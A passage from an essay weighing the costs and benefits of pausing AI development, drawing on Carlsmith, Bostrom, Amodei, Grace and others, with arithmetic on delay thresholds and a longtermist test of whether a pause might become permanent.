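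Carlsmith extends Bostrom's test of whether a year's delay is worthwhile from people alive today to humanity as a whole. At today's death rate, a year's delay is roughly worthwhile for people alive now if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.75 percentage points. For humanity's long-term future, a reduction of 0.1 points is enough, because he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Unlike the public proposals, he appeals directly to the interests of future generations, and says ignoring them here would be "a morally glaring omission".

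Both thresholds depend on the assumption that a superintelligence would work perfectly from its first day. If it took years to cure most diseases, or left some of the danger from war and pandemics in place, a year's delay would do less harm. The delay would do more harm if the world became more dangerous in the meantime.

The same arithmetic can test whether Amodei's waiting period is worthwhile. According to Lifland, applying a 60–90 day wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If cures were delayed by as long, the wait would have to lower the risk from AI by about a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile for people alive now. For the long-term future, a reduction of about a thirtieth of a percentage point would be enough. The first reduction should seem modest to anyone who takes the risk from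 AI seriously, and the second almost trivial.

The steps Anthropic has taken on its own would cause shorter delays. It has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the rapid phase of AI progress would delay the same milestone by about four weeks. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would push the milestone back by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

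Slowing down also helps more at some stages than at others. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that safety researchers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project disagrees about the length, because it doesn't think the problem can be solved in a year or two.

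Carlsmith also criticises advocates of restraint who sometimes talk as if delay were worthwhile even when the risk from AI is 1% or less, however slowly it is falling, and those who would lift restrictions only after a formal proof of safety. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* shows why such standards can be too high even for someone who cares about the far future. Suppose the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year and the risk from other causes is 0.1% a year. At a launch risk of 20%, waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk, which is clearly worth it. At 1%, waiting removes only 0.1 percentage points, no more than the risk from other causes during that year. Developers should then launch, even though a 1% chance of extinction is not safe.

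#### Stopping for too long

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, says she thinks people worry far too much about overregulating AI. She argues that the stakes of regulating it too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little, and that most badly designed rules would merely slow things down by accident.

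Whether Grace is right depends on whose interests count. Suppose a pause lasts ten years longer than it should. At Carlsmith's rate, humanity loses about 1% of its long-term future, and around 600 million people die before superintelligence can help them. If it would have saved them all, the loss to people alive now is comparable to a 7% or 8% chance of everyone being killed. A longtermist could still agree with Grace about such a pause, but people who are 70 today would have good reason to object.

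This reverses the usual disagreement, in which longtermists ask people alive today to make sacrifices and their critics object. Here a longtermist can treat an error that does great harm to people alive today as minor, and should worry only about a permanent pause.

### Whether a pause could become permanent

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists among the objections to slowing down the worry that we will never build powerful AI and will "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". Some supporters of a pause do want it to last a very long time. Alexander's preferred plan includes the option of strengthening a pause so that it could continue indefinitely. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

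*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, argues that a temporary pause could become a lasting one. It gives a 10–50% chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering, but other pauses lasted. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty that still stands, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and later abandoned nuclear power altogether.

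An AI pause would be especially hard to lift if the law required proof of safety, because a dangerous system might behave well in every test. Developers would also keep accumulating chips and ideas during the pause, so the first models after it might be far more capable than the last ones before it. Governments that expected this jump could keep postponing the restart. The October 2025 statement is open to this objection because it sets no deadline for reaching scientific consensus or winning public support. The objection applies much less to Amodei's waiting periods, because each ends after a set time unless an agency extends it.

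A government could write an expiry date into the law, so that a pause would end unless parliament renewed it. But the pause might then lapse while the systems were still unsafe, just because a coalition had collapsed or the pause's supporters had lost an election.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that investors would be the obstacle. AI has advanced quickly because companies have spent ever larger sums on it, and if a pause broke that momentum, restarting might be difficult. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate existential risk now. However, wolajacy accepts that computing would continue to get cheaper. If so, a later generation could restart with much less money, and the loss of investors would explain a long delay better than a permanent one.

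The indefinite-pause essay argues that if the cost of training a dangerous system eventually falls to about the price of a house, a ban will fail unless someone can watch everybody. Raising the price of chips tenfold might delay this by only about a decade, and new algorithms are harder to control than chips because a few people can develop them on a small scale. The essay concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a world government and a police state.

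These arguments imply that an accidental permanent pause is unlikely, because AI will become so cheap that somebody builds it unless a very powerful authority prevents them. Grace adds that people are unlikely to forget forever about something they badly want. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

#### The longtermist test

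A permanent pause might itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died because of it, since humanity might never develop much further. Whether a longtermist should run this risk depends on four quantities:

- x, the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead now
- y, the risk if they go ahead after a pause
- q, the chance that the pause never ends
- n, the value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of one with safe superintelligence

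Leaving aside other dangers during the pause, pausing is better when

(1 − q)(1 − y) + q × n > 1 − x

The table assumes that a pause would lower the risk to 5%. It shows how high the chance of a permanent pause could be before pausing became the worse choice.

| Risk if developers go ahead now | n = 0 | n = 0.5 | n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% | Any |
| 20% | 16% | 33% | Any |
| 50% | 47% | Any | Any |

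"Any" means that pausing is better unless it is certain to be permanent. The essay's 10–50% figure can't be used directly in the formula, because it covers any open-ended delay of more than ten years, and most such delays would presumably end.

The value of n depends largely on the time of perils hypothesis. If people could make pandemics and nuclear war very unlikely by other means, a future without superintelligence might be nearly as long and as good as one with it. But suppose other risks stay at 0.1% a year for ever unless safe superintelligence cuts them to one in a million per century. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average without it and 100 million years with it, so n would be about a hundred-thousandth. If safe superintelligence would end the danger, surviving the present is much more valuable, but never building it would be a disaster.

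Even so, a very long pause does much less harm to the far future than a permanent one. Suppose that once the pause has reduced the risk from AI, each later decade brings a 10% chance that people decide to resume development. The chance that they have resumed is 65% after a century and over 99% after five centuries. If other risks total 0.1% a year, the chance that another catastrophe comes first is only about 9%. Cutting the risk from AI from 20% to 5% would still just about justify that delay on longtermist grounds, although almost everyone alive today would have died before it ended.

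The calculation in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* assumes that the civilisation that eventually restarts will be equally good. The indefinite-pause essay questions this because, if human values are fragile, we should expect them to change over a delay of thousands of years, perhaps for the worse. They might also improve, and some people want a pause partly to give humanity time to reflect. Such changes matter little for a pause of five years but a good deal for one of five thousand.

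A police state is a more serious danger, because it could make q large by ensuring that nobody ever went ahead. The power needed to do this would also help it stay in control. A longtermist would then have lost the benefits of superintelligence and might also have created a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, worries most about international versions of it that concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage.

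Steel's consistency test therefore separates the proposals better than ranking them by how cautious they are. Outside evaluators and a waiting period of a few months pass easily, since neither could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe. An international pause passes if the countries that join can check on one another without watching everyone else, and can agree to end it. A worldwide ban that relied on universal surveillance and had no workable way to end would fail, because it would risk one permanent loss to guard against another.
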